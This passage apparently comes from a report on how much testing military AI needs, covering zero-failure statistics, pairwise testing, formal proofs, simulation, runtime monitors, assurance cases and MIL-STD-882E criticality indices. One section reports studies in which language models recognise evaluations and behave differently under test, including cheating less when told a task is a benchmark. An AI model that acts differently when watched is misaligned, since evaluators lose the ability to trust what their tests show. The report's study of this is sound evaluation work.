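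Whether the credit is reasonable depends on what supports the prior. Littlewood and Strigini considered a developer whose last n products all met their requirements. An observer with no other information should give the next product a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting its requirements too. By that formula, a 90 per cent prior needs eight earlier successes and no failures. Few developers of military AI could show eight closely similar systems that have all proved reliable in service. Other evidence, such as analysis of how a model works, might justify a stronger prior.

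Zhao and colleagues also calculated how much testing in one place counts towards proving safety in another. After 69 million miles without a death in one city, an assessor who is 99 per cent sure that the cars will be at least as safe in a second city needs another 19 million miles there. An assessor who is only 80 per cent sure needs 170 million. An army that moves a tested system to another theatre faces the same problem, usually with less reason to believe that the two places are alike.

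### What the trials have to resemble

The calculations assume that each trial is independent of the others. Suppose a drone films 20 passes over a vehicle and records 30 images on each. Testers may count 600 successes and claim a reliability of 0.995. But if the images from one pass always succeed or fail together, the testers have only 20 independent trials, which support a claim of 0.86. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) presents a Bayesian method for such cases, in which the assessor also states how confident they are that one failure makes the next more or less likely.

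Testers also have to include each kind of input in the same proportion as in real use, as Littlewood and Strigini emphasised. Otherwise, the failure rate they measure will not apply in service. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) applies this requirement to AI, where a few errors are almost inevitable and testers have to judge a model by how often it fails.

In war, the enemy helps to choose those proportions. Suppose a recogniser finds 98 per cent of vehicles in the open and 60 per cent of those under netting. If 5 per cent of the vehicles in the trials are under netting, its overall reliability is

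0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.961

If the enemy then puts 80 per cent of its vehicles under netting, reliability falls to

0.20 × 0.98 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.676

The recogniser has not changed, and the testers measured it correctly, but an enemy who learns that netting works against it will use more netting. A driverless car can also meet unfamiliar weather, but the weather does not get worse because the car handles it badly.

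*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to a system-safety mailing list, agrees that assumptions of unchanging conditions are normally wrong but defends the arithmetic as a check on over-optimistic claims. For example, 200 successful trials are too few to support a claim of 0.999 reliability, even if every assumption holds. After 3,000 trials, the army still needs a reason to believe that the trials resemble the war it expects. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) therefore says that an explicit argument linking the test conditions to the fielded system is as necessary as the evidence itself.

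### Covering the combinations

Testers can guard against an enemy's choice of conditions by testing each set separately. Suppose a target recogniser has to work in four terrains, with four kinds of concealment, in three kinds of weather, by day and by night. That makes 4 × 4 × 3 × 2, or 96, combinations. At 59 trials each, testers need 5,664 trials. If the recogniser passes them all, the army can claim a reliability of at least 0.95 in every combination, and therefore in any mix the enemy chooses.

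If the army spreads only 59 trials evenly at random across the combinations, it could easily miss a serious weakness. A recogniser that always fails in one of the 96 combinations, and only there, has an overall reliability of about 0.99 and a 54 per cent chance of passing. An enemy who discovered that combination could defeat the recogniser every time.

But even 5,664 trials may not be enough in practice. A recogniser with a reliability of 0.999 in every combination would pass them all only about once in 290 attempts. If testers allow one failure in each combination, they need 93 trials for each of the 96 combinations, or 8,928 in total, and the same recogniser has a 68 per cent chance of passing. Adding conditions quickly makes this approach impossible. The eleven factors in the landmine study, with three values each, would require more than 10 million trials at 59 per combination.

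Combinatorial testing reduces the number of combinations. It relies on the idea that many software failures depend on only one or two settings, such as fog at night, whatever the other settings are. In pairwise testing, the most common form, testers make sure that every possible pair of settings occurs in at least one trial. They need at least 16 combinations here, because each of the four terrains has to occur with each of the four kinds of concealment, and 16 turn out to be enough:

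| Terrain | No concealment | Netting | Foliage | Smoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | Clear, day | Rain, night | Fog, night | Clear, day |
| Forest | Rain, day | Clear, night | Clear, night | Fog, day |
| Town | Fog, night | Clear, day | Clear, day | Rain, night |
| Mountain | Clear, night | Fog, day | Rain, day | Clear, night |

The trials pair every terrain with each of the three kinds of weather and with both day and night, and they do the same for every kind of concealment. If the recogniser consistently fails in fog at night, the trials in the desert or the town will reveal it. But no trial takes place in a forest at night in rain, so pairwise testing will miss a failure that occurs only in those conditions.

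Pairwise testing also does not give a failure rate for each combination. One success in a desert with netting, at night and in rain, is very little evidence of how often the recogniser would succeed there. Testers could run 59 trials in each of the 16 combinations tested, or 944 in total, but the other 80 of the 96 would still have none. The share of the 16 trials that succeed does not measure overall reliability either, because the table does not reflect how often each combination occurs in service. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* makes this objection to using combinatorial testing for AI. The method is still useful for finding failures with few trials, and testers can then run more trials where they find them.

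### Measuring whether the test data are adequate

Developers of ordinary software often judge their tests by coverage, such as the share of lines of code that the tests run. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, consider such measures inadequate for machine learning because a model's behaviour depends so heavily on its data. One image may run every line of an image recogniser's code but reveal almost nothing about how it handles other images. Some researchers instead measure how many of a neural network's internal units the tests activate, but that does not show whether the test images resemble those from a battlefield.

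US Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 requires operational testers to define criteria for adequate testing. It sets no minimum number of trials, but gives two examples of what testers could measure.

One factor is the diversity of the test data, meaning how much they differ from the training data. A model can score well by memorising its training images if the test images are almost copies of them. The department therefore requires an independent test set that shares no items with the data used to build the model and that testers withhold from the developers. The set has to include familiar and new conditions, and testers should enlarge it over time.

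The other is how closely the test data match the operating environment. Testers can check which combinations of features occur in the environment but not in the test set. For example, the 16 combinations in the table include every pair of settings but only 60 of the 128 possible sets of three, or 47 per cent. A programme could require a higher percentage for conditions in which failure would be especially serious.

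Testers need to measure both how much a test set differs from the training data and how closely it matches the expected environment. A test set can differ greatly from the training data because it contains scenes the system will never encounter, and it can match the expected environment closely while repeating images the model has already learned. Neither measure gives a failure rate, so testers still need enough trials in the conditions that matter.

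Testers also cannot compare the test data with the real environment of a future war. The department tells them to base the independent test set on existing scenarios, such as those defence planners use. A close match with these scenarios shows that the data fit what the planners expect, but an enemy has good reason to act differently.

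## How far can predictability and explanation stand in for trials?

A proof or a physical argument can cover conditions that no trial has sampled, including those an enemy will choose. For a route planner, logic can replace trials of the algorithm altogether. For most learned models, engineers have only partial substitutes, and what each one proves depends on which property it concerns:

- **Reliability** is how often a system succeeds.
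- **Predictability** is how well a person can tell in advance what the system will do in a given situation.
- **Explainability** is how well a person can find out why the system produced a particular output.
- **Transparency** is how much people can inspect of the way a system was built and tested, such as its training data, code and test records.

A system can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose two image recognisers each have a reliability of 0.95. The first fails on every image that contains snow, which is 5 per cent of them, and on no others. The second fails just as often, but nobody can predict when. A commander can avoid all of the first recogniser's errors by not using it in snow, even if nobody can explain why it fails there, but has no such rule for the second.

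Predictability can increase or reduce the amount of testing needed. If a mission requires it, testers need more evidence. Suppose an air force wants pilots to anticipate at least 95 per cent of the manoeuvres of a drone that flies beside them. Testers would have to ask pilots what the drone will do next and compare their answers with what it does. Under the zero-failure rule, they would need 59 correct predictions in a row for 95 per cent confidence, as well as evidence that the manoeuvres succeed. A requirement for explainability also adds work. *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, a checklist for American defence programmes, includes questions about how testers have checked that outputs are understandable and whether users can understand how the system produces them.

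But a system that is predictable by design may need fewer trials. In the earlier example, testing a recogniser separately in all 96 combinations of terrain, concealment, weather and time of day took 5,664 trials. If the recogniser uses radar, which does not depend on daylight, testers may be able to treat day and night as one condition and halve the number to 2,832. This is justified only if nothing else that affects the radar images changes between day and night. If crews hide their vehicles differently at night, for example, the images will differ.

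### Formal verification

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated range. A very small network shows how this works. Suppose it decides whether a ground robot should brake, using the robot's speed v and its distance d from an obstacle, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The network has two internal units:

A = v − d, or 0 if that is negative

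B = d − 0.2, or 0 if that is negative

The robot brakes if its score, A − B − 0.3, is greater than 0. Engineers want to prove that it always brakes when the speed v is at least 0.8 and the distance d is at most 0.3. Within those limits, A is at least 0.8 − 0.3, or 0.5, and B is at most 0.3 − 0.2, or 0.1. The score is therefore at least 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.3, or 0.1. This proves that the robot brakes for every combination of speed and distance in the range, which no number of trials could do.

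In larger networks, such limits become too loose to prove much, because they combine worst cases that can't all occur together. An exact proof has to account for which units are at 0 and which are not. Each unit doubles the number of cases, so 300 units give 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Software can rule out most of these without examining each one. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved several properties of networks with 300 such units, taken from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. Later tools can handle larger networks, but the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that formal verification can take too much computing for very large systems and may not suit complex interactions with the physical world.

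Another problem, besides size, is that engineers can state the braking rule in terms of speed and distance but have no equivalent definition of a tank. They can still prove narrower properties. For example, the simplified image model described earlier compared a weighted sum of the pixels with a threshold, and changing every pixel by one shade could shift the sum by at most 164. If an image's sum is more than 164 above the threshold, no attacker who changes each pixel by at most one shade can alter the label. The proof applies only to that image and that kind of attack. It does not show that the label was right, and it does not cover changes such as netting or snow.

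A representative of the chip company NVIDIA, which develops software for driverless cars, told the National Academies committee that no known formal method can demonstrate the correctness of AI. The proofs above are compatible with this because each establishes one property, not overall correctness. A proof also covers only the component that engineers have modelled, so the robot would still hit the obstacle if its sensor gave the wrong distance.

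### Simulation

Testers can simulate thousands of trials in conditions too dangerous or expensive to create on a test range. But each result shows what happened in the simulator, so testers also need to know how often the real system would have done the same.

Suppose testers run 59 live trials, repeat each in the simulator, and get the same result every time. They can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the simulator is right at least 95 per cent of the time. They then run 2,995 more simulated trials without a failure, which supports a simulated failure rate of no more than 0.1 per cent. The real failure rate could still be as high as 5.1 per cent, the sum of that 0.1 per cent and the 5 per cent of cases in which the simulator might be wrong. If all 59 live trials succeeded, they would have supported a limit of 5 per cent without the simulator.

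Engineers can justify stronger claims from simulated results if they understand the physics behind the simulator, as they often do for an airframe. They usually have less reason to trust simulated images, because small differences from real ones may change a network's output. The Department of Defense therefore uses simulation to complement live testing rather than replace it. It advises testers to run the system's actual software in the simulator and to check that simulated results have the same average and variation as live ones. Some decision-making software works properly only at normal speed, which limits how much testers can speed up simulated trials.

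Testers can also move towards the real system in stages. The department describes a sequence from simulated flight to cheap small drones, then a modified fighter, the X-62A, and finally the intended aircraft. At each stage, testers can compare the results with the simulator's predictions before risking a more expensive machine. Simulation is most useful for finding failures and choosing which live trials to run, but it can rarely replace the live trials that measure how often the system fails.

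### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is a simpler component that checks an AI model during use and overrides it or switches it off when the model crosses a limit. Engineers can often prove the monitor correct or test it exhaustively, even when they can't do so for the model.

Suppose a neural network flies a drone that must never descend below 100 metres, and a monitor can take control if the drone gets too low. The monitor reads the drone's height and rate of descent and continually calculates how much height a recovery would take. If the drone is descending at 20 metres per second and the monitor needs half a second to take control, the drone loses 10 metres before the recovery begins. If the drone then slows its descent by 5 metres per second every second, it loses another 40 metres. The monitor therefore has to start taking control at 150 metres or higher. If the sensors, the switch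 and the recovery all work, the drone won't go below 100 metres whatever the network does, so testers don't need thousands of flights to show that the network respects the limit.

They still need to test whether the drone can do its mission. A monitor that keeps overriding the network may keep the drone safe but stop it from reaching its target. The Department of Defense also warns that engineers may struggle to define a safety boundary with many dimensions and to check it in real time. For a target recogniser, the most important limit may be impossible to check, because a monitor that could reliably tell when the recogniser had mistaken an ambulance for a missile launcher would itself be a better recogniser. A monitor can still check simpler conditions, such as whether the radar is viewing a vehicle from an angle absent from the training data.

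The monitor and the handover also need their own tests. The department's guidebook describes how, in 2023, a team used System-Theoretic Process Analysis on a drone controlled by a neural network before its flight tests. In this method, analysts take each command in a system and ask what would happen if it were missing, wrong, mistimed or the wrong length. The drone had already been through the required airworthiness and safety processes, but the team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the test procedures. The issues included inadequate protection against exceeding flight limits and a possibly unsafe manoeuvre for returning control to a human. The analysis found these problems without a flight, but it could not show how often they would occur.

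### Two channels and an arbiter

Designers can keep a single error from causing harm by adding a monitor or by giving two separate channels the same task. NVIDIA showed the National Academies committee a design that pairs a neural network with software that follows written rules. A third component, the arbiter, chooses between their outputs according to the risk.

If each channel fails 1 time in 100 and the failures are independent, both fail together 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or 1 time in 10,000. But the channels may also have a common-cause failure, meaning that both fail for the same reason. Suppose a tenth of each channel's failures have a shared cause, such as ice on a camera that both use. The shared cause then defeats both channels 1 time in 1,000, and each also fails separately 9 times in 1,000. The chance that both fail is about

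0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108

That is 1 time in 925, about eleven times as often as with independent failures. The shared cause accounts for almost all of it.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both channels fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 time in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 time in 5,050 |
| 10% | 1 time in 925 |
| 50% | 1 time in 199 |
| 100% | 1 time in 100 |

As with the pair of recognisers described earlier, testing each channel separately saves trials only if the army has other grounds for treating the channels as independent, such as their use of different sensors and methods. NVIDIA considered it impossible to capture the common-cause failures of combined neural networks in testing, so its design uses written rules for one channel. The company claimed the lower failure rate only for channels that are sufficiently independent and free from common causes of failure.

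The calculation also assumes that the arbiter chooses correctly whenever one channel is right. If it can't determine which channel is right, it can take the safer action, such as holding fire or asking a person. If failures are independent, exactly one channel would be wrong in about 2 per cent of cases, so a system examining 1,000 vehicles would refer roughly 20 of them to a person.

### Explanations and the people who use them

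An explanation can show that a model is right for the wrong reason. A common method for image recognisers is a heat map that marks the pixels with the most influence on the label. If the map for a picture of a tank highlights the trees behind it, testers have reason to suspect that the model relies on the background. Shaya's experiment with blanked-out vehicles raised the same suspicion more directly, but measuring how much accuracy fell took trials on new terrain. Explanations can help testers choose their trials, but they do not provide a failure rate.

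Explanations may also misrepresent the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reports that some explanation methods produced almost the same heat maps after the trained numbers inside image networks were replaced with random ones. Those maps could not have depended much on what the networks had learned.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that explanations can control some risks by helping users avoid mishaps. This works only if users catch more errors with an explanation than without one. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments that tested this with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment.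 Some participants could see how it calculated its answer, while others saw only the answer.

Participants who saw the workings of the simpler model were better at predicting its output. But participants who saw a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large errors, apparently because they had too much information to take in. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had participants judge reviews and answer law-school admission questions with advice from an AI. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

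Explanations can reduce reliance on an AI's wrong answers when they make checking an answer much less work. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, reports this effect from five studies in which a total of 731 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI. By analogy, an image-recognition system might help an analyst more by showing a vehicle it has identified beside a reference photograph than by showing a heat map.

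None of these participants were soldiers in combat, so an army would need to run its own test. It could plant wrong alerts among correct ones, show explanations to only half of its analysts, and count how many wrong alerts each group accepts and how many correct ones it rejects. Until it has such results, an army has little reason to run fewer trials of a system just because the system explains its outputs. A full explanation is also not always necessary. One speaker told the National Academies committee that some systems may perform so well that leaders will have to decide whether to field them without one.

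### Language models that recognise a test

Trials are informative only if a system behaves in them as it would in service. Armed forces already use language models to help select targets, but many language models can recognise a test and could therefore behave differently in it. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, could recognise tests of whether it behaved as its developers intended, and often understood the exact purpose of the tests. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models went from having almost no ability to recognise tests to nearly matching American models in a few months.

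A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models whose output stated that they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise did. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on a newer model that points the other way. peralice gave two Anthropic models a task that they could complete by cheating, with and without a line stating that the task was part of a behavioural benchmark. With the line, Fable 5.2 cheated in 7 per cent of attempts, down from 34 per cent, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment used one task, and peralice called the work very tentative.

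OpenAI researchers found a difference in the opposite direction, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). They tested whether six models respected warnings and compared the results with similar situations in records of real use. The models succeeded less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test attempts and in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real cases.

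Success seemed to depend most on how the models interpreted the purpose of the test. They succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts when they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, but in only 22.8 per cent when they identified it as a test of resisting malicious instructions. The researchers matched the test and real situations only approximately, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the tasks.

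Because the error can go in either direction, testers cannot correct for it by adding a fixed safety margin. More trials of the same kind don't help, since they only measure behaviour under test more precisely. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned so often that it was being tested that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. Anthropic has acknowledged that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, as Kumari reported in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

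Testers can at least measure how easily a model can recognise a test before they rely on it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark partly for this purpose. Testers may have to repeat this check for each new model. Infobae reported that OpenAI found a test environment could seem realistic to one generation of models but artificial to the next. Comparing a test with records of real use gives stronger evidence, but an army has few such records before it fields a system.

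### Assurance cases

Proofs, simulations, monitors and trials each support a different claim, so officials need a way to combine them. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It starts with an overall claim, divides it into smaller ones that evidence can support, and records the reasons for doubting each one, which the Department of Defense calls "defeaters".

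Suppose an army claims that a radar recogniser is acceptable for finding vehicles in northern Norway in winter, provided that an analyst checks every alert. Part of the case might look like this:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recogniser finds at least 95% of vehicles in snow | The trials were independent and matched the planned use | 59 passes over vehicles without a miss | All the passes took place on one range |
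| It does not label images from unfamiliar angles | A monitor compares the radar's angle with a list of permitted angles | A proof of the monitor's logic and tests of the switch | The radar may report the wrong angle |
| Analysts reject most false alerts | Each alert appears beside a reference photograph | A trial with planted errors | The analysts were rested and expected errors |

For each doubt, the army can collect more evidence, narrow the claim or accept the risk. If it doubts that the recogniser will work on other terrain, it might run trials on a second range, or approve the recogniser only for terrain like that of the first. More passes on the first range would not remove that doubt. The case therefore helps officials decide which trials to add, as well as how many.

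The case as a whole is harder to judge. If reviewers think each of the three claims has a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true could be as low as 85 per cent. The reviewers' estimates may also be little more than opinion. The aim is justified confidence, meaning confidence no greater than the evidence supports.

David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, connected this idea to the decision to field a system. In his definition, which the National Academies committee recommended to the Air Force, a system is trustworthy to the extent that the people meant to work with it dependably use it correctly and, when they do, it dependably does its job well and dependably avoids doing undesirable things. A system is assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its use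 in specified contexts.

Under Tate's definitions, a system can be trustworthy before it is assured if it works well but nobody has the evidence to show it. Testing is meant to supply the evidence that the assurance argument lacks. The third condition also covers users, so an explanation that leads analysts to accept wrong alerts makes the whole system less trustworthy, even if the recogniser is unchanged.

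Kapusta and colleagues, most of whom work in the Pentagon's digital and AI office, turned similar ideas into a process for American defence programmes. Developers make the case that a system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. In the first phase, they break this claim into smaller ones and decide what evidence each one needs and who will review it. In the second, they assess the system, fix the problems they find and repeat until the reviewers accept the case. In the third, which lasts as long as the system is in service, they reassess it at regular intervals and after major changes.

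The process is meant to catch problems that separate reviews can miss. For example, a safety board may approve a robot's mechanical parts and a security team may check its software without either asking whether a misleading image could make the robot move dangerously. But the framework does not set an acceptable level of performance or risk, and the paper acknowledges that programs need more detail before they can apply it.

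Critics object that people who have already decided to field a system can write an assurance case to justify the decision. The Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft is a precedent. In 2006, one caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case (an assurance case about safety), but the people who prepared it had missed the danger. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that they had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

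Defenders of assurance cases reply that the cases can be written to resist this bias. Haddon-Cave himself recommended keeping them but making them shorter and more focused on risk. Authors who must record defeaters at least have to look for reasons the system might fail, and reviewers can see from a written argument which assumptions to attack. A decision based on an official's unwritten judgement can be just as biased and is harder to challenge.

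The reply is persuasive only if someone outside the programme can reject the case. Kapusta and colleagues require developers to fix the claims and the rules for review before the main assessments, which makes them harder to change later. But they also leave developers to set the criteria by which others judge the system. Before testing begins, an independent reviewer could ask officials which results would lead them to reject the system. If they cannot name any, further trials will not affect the decision.

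## How do the consequences of failure set the depth of testing?

Officials can accept more doubt about a system when its failure would do less harm. A tool that orders too many spare tyres wastes money, but a recognition system that mistakes an ambulance for a missile launcher may get everyone inside killed. American safety engineers use the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually known as MIL-STD-882E, to set the required work according to these consequences.

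For hardware, the standard rates a hazard by the severity and probability of the mishap it could cause (an unintended event that causes death, injury or damage). On the standard's example scale, a mishap is improbable if its probability is below one in a million. Under the zero-failure rule, testers would need about 3 million trials to show this with 95 per cent confidence. Engineers can't estimate the reliability of software as they do for hardware, so for software the standard replaces probability with control, meaning how much the software can do before a person or another mechanism can stop it.

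### From severity to required work

The standard has four levels of severity, based on harm to people, financial loss and environmental damage. A catastrophic mishap could kill someone, disable someone permanently and totally, or cost at least $10 million. A critical one could cause a permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. A marginal one could make someone miss a day's work or cause at least $100,000 of damage, and anything less severe is negligible.

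There are five categories of control:

- **Autonomous** software controls hardware, and nothing can reliably intervene in time to prevent a mishap.
- **Semi-autonomous** software controls hardware but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to intervene. The category also covers displays that an operator must act on immediately to prevent a mishap.
- **Redundant fault-tolerant** software issues commands that a person or another component must complete, or supplies information for critical decisions. Several independent safeguards cover each hazard.
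- **Influential** software gives an operator safety-related information, but the operator does not have to act on it to avoid a mishap.
- **No safety impact** covers everything else.

Assessors combine severity and control to find the software criticality index, on which 1 is the most demanding level. Whitford reproduces the matrix in a briefing for defence engineers:

| Control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
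|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault-tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index then fixes the level of rigor, the minimum set of analyses and tests that the programme has to complete:

| Index | What engineers must analyse | What they must test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In-depth safety testing |
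| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In-depth safety testing |
| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In-depth safety testing |
| 4 | Nothing further | Safety testing |
| 5 | Nothing further | No safety testing |

If a programme leaves the tasks for index 1 unfinished, assessors must record the software's contribution to the system's risk as high. They must record it as serious for index 2, medium for index 3 and low for index 4. The programme can then pay for the missing work or ask the responsible official to accept the risk.

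### A predictor, a target list and a munition

The same software can have a different index in a different job. Consider a model that predicts when a helicopter's gearbox will wear out. A gearbox failure in flight may kill the crew, so the severity is catastrophic. While mechanics keep to their normal inspection schedule and use the model only to add inspections, the model is influential and its index is 3. If the unit drops the scheduled inspections to save money, a missed warning could let the gearbox fail. An assessor could then reasonably call the model semi-autonomous, which would give it the more critical index of 1.

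The second case is a tool that marks possible missile launchers in drone footage for an analyst. The worst mishap, a strike on civilians, is again catastrophic. If other sensors and a second team independently check each suggestion, the tool fits the redundant fault-tolerant category and its index is 2. But an assessor could also argue that the tool is only influential, because the analyst can avoid a mishap by ignoring it. Its index would then be 3, so a tool described as advice would need less analysis than one with independent safeguards.

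That result is odd because the influential category suits information that an operator can safely do without. Unlike a gearbox warning, which does harm when it fails to appear, a target suggestion can do harm when an analyst follows it. The freedom to ignore the suggestion is therefore a safeguard only if the analyst uses that freedom.

A munition that selects its own target can kill the wrong people. If nobody can stop it after launch, it is autonomous and its index is 1. If an operator has time to call it off, it is semi-autonomous, but its index is still 1, so for catastrophic failures, adding an abort button does not reduce the required work.

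| System | Use | Control | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gearbox predictor | Adds to scheduled inspections | Influential | 3 |
| Gearbox predictor | Replaces scheduled inspections | Semi-autonomous | 1 |
| Target tool | Treated as advice | Influential | 3 |
| Target tool | Several independent checks | Redundant fault-tolerant | 2 |
| Munition | Operator can call it off | Semi-autonomous | 1 |
| Munition | Nobody can call it off | Autonomous | 1 |

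### What the index leaves out for AI

The level of rigor does not specify a number of trials. The three highest levels all require "in-depth" safety testing and differ only in how much of the software must be analysed first. *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide from the US services' software safety authorities (JS-SSA), gives more detail on the tasks.

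The highest level also adds less for a learned model than it appears to. Moving from index 2 to index 1 adds an analysis of the code, but what a neural network recognises depends on parameters set by training. Engineers could therefore check every line of code and still not learn that the network relies on the background.

In January 2021, Air Force Materiel Command drafted a successor, MIL-STD-882F. Its cover letter called the existing guidance on machine learning and AI "woefully lacking", according to *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023). The draft included an AI criticality index, which the National Academies committee expected to set the level of rigor for assuring AI software. But Green reported in October 2023 that the index and its matrix were still under development, so nobody could yet apply them to the three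 cases.

The department does not appear to have issued 882F. In October 2024, *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) described a Pentagon group's review of the current standard. The group's technical experts had identified 62 gaps, but the group had not yet recommended whether to revise the standard, cancel it or adopt one from outside government. The Air Force would prepare 882F only if the group recommended a revision and a standardization council approved it. The department did update 882E in September 2023, but to carry out part of its plan to reduce civilian harm.

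Green also described a possible way to fill the gap, proposed by Bruce Nagy, a US Navy engineer. Developers would choose from 14 tasks covering requirements, architecture, algorithm design, code and testing, according to how much confidence they need in an AI function. Each task includes questions that help them judge whether the function is safe and reliable. The Army's Aviation and Missile Command has worked on its own approach, which Mutuel (2024) presented in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*.

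### Failures that are not mishaps

If a recogniser overlooks an enemy tank, the unit relying on it may lose the battle, even though the failure is not a mishap in the ordinary sense. A safety standard therefore covers only some of the consequences that matter to an army. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) lists reliability and the mitigation of harm as separate principles.

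For operational testing, US Department of Defense (DoD) Manual 5000.101 requires two broader assessments, a "risk-based level of test" assessment and a mission-based risk assessment. DoD Manual 5000.100, *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024), explains how they work.

For the first, which sets how much independent testing a programme needs, the manual suggests nine factors:

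- the complexity of the system
- the degree of user engagement
- the quality of the requirements
- the quality of the plans for fielding it
- how closely the test environments resemble operations
- the adequacy of the contractor's and developmental tests
- the quality and extent of the contractor's support
- how much testers know about the development process and the quality of the product
- how sensitive the system is to failure or compromise

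Only the last factor is directly about the consequences of failure. Most of the others are about how far testers can rely on existing evidence and plans. For example, if the contractor has already run 300 sound trials of the target tool in snow, independent testers may need fewer of their own before a winter deployment, but they can reuse little of that evidence if all 300 took place in a desert. The manual gives no weights or formula for combining the factors, so two teams with the same facts could choose different depths of testing.

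The mission-based assessment covers the unit, its mission, the terrain and climate, and everything the enemy might do, including attacks on the AI. Analysts apply System-Theoretic Process Analysis, the method used to find 50 safety-critical issues in the drone controlled by a neural network. They look for the weaknesses that matter most to the mission and use them to set the scope of the operational tests. They update the assessment as the system and the threat change.

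Assessing the consequences of failure can change where testers run their trials more than how many they run. In the earlier example, testing a recogniser 59 times in each of 96 combinations of conditions took 5,664 trials. Suppose the mission assessment finds that errors would do by far the most harm in 12 of them, such as those in towns with heavy civilian traffic. Testers could require a reliability of 0.99 in those 12, which takes 299 trials each, and 0.90 in the other 84, which takes 29 each. The total rises by only 6 per cent, to 6,024 trials, while the failure rate allowed in the 12 most harmful combinations falls to a fifth of its earlier level.

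The National Academies committee proposed a simpler distinction between mission- and safety-critical systems and all others. It advised the Air Force to apply much more rigor to the critical ones, from design until they leave service. Testers would examine their reliability, repeatability, predictability, safety and security, and how well people can direct them. If several systems work in a network, testers would assess each one separately and then the network as a whole.

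Under MIL-STD-882E, a function is safety-critical if the worst mishap it could cause is catastrophic or critical, however little control the software has. All three example systems are therefore safety-critical, including the gearbox predictor. The committee's distinction thus guards against treating a dangerous system as minor because a person could prevent the harm. Including mission-critical systems also covers the case of the overlooked tank. But the committee did not define exactly where the boundary lies, and a programme short of money has a reason to argue that its system belongs on the side with easier requirements.

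### When approval becomes a habit

Human approval can reduce the analysis required. If a targeting tool is reclassified from semi-autonomous to influential because an analyst must approve every suggestion, its index changes from 1 to 3, and engineers no longer have to analyse its design or code. That is reasonable if the analyst catches the tool's errors, but people may accept a machine's advice without checking it properly, a tendency called automation bias.

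*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone mission in which participants briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then classified one of the images from memory and decided whether to fire. A robot gave its own answer, and participants could change their minds. The robot's answers were random, but participants reversed their decision in most cases where it disagreed. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent.

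The experiment shows that people can give up correct judgements for worthless advice when they are unsure, but not how often trained analysts would do so with footage they can replay. Deferring to a machine that is more accurate is also sensible, so changing one's mind is not in itself a sign of bias.

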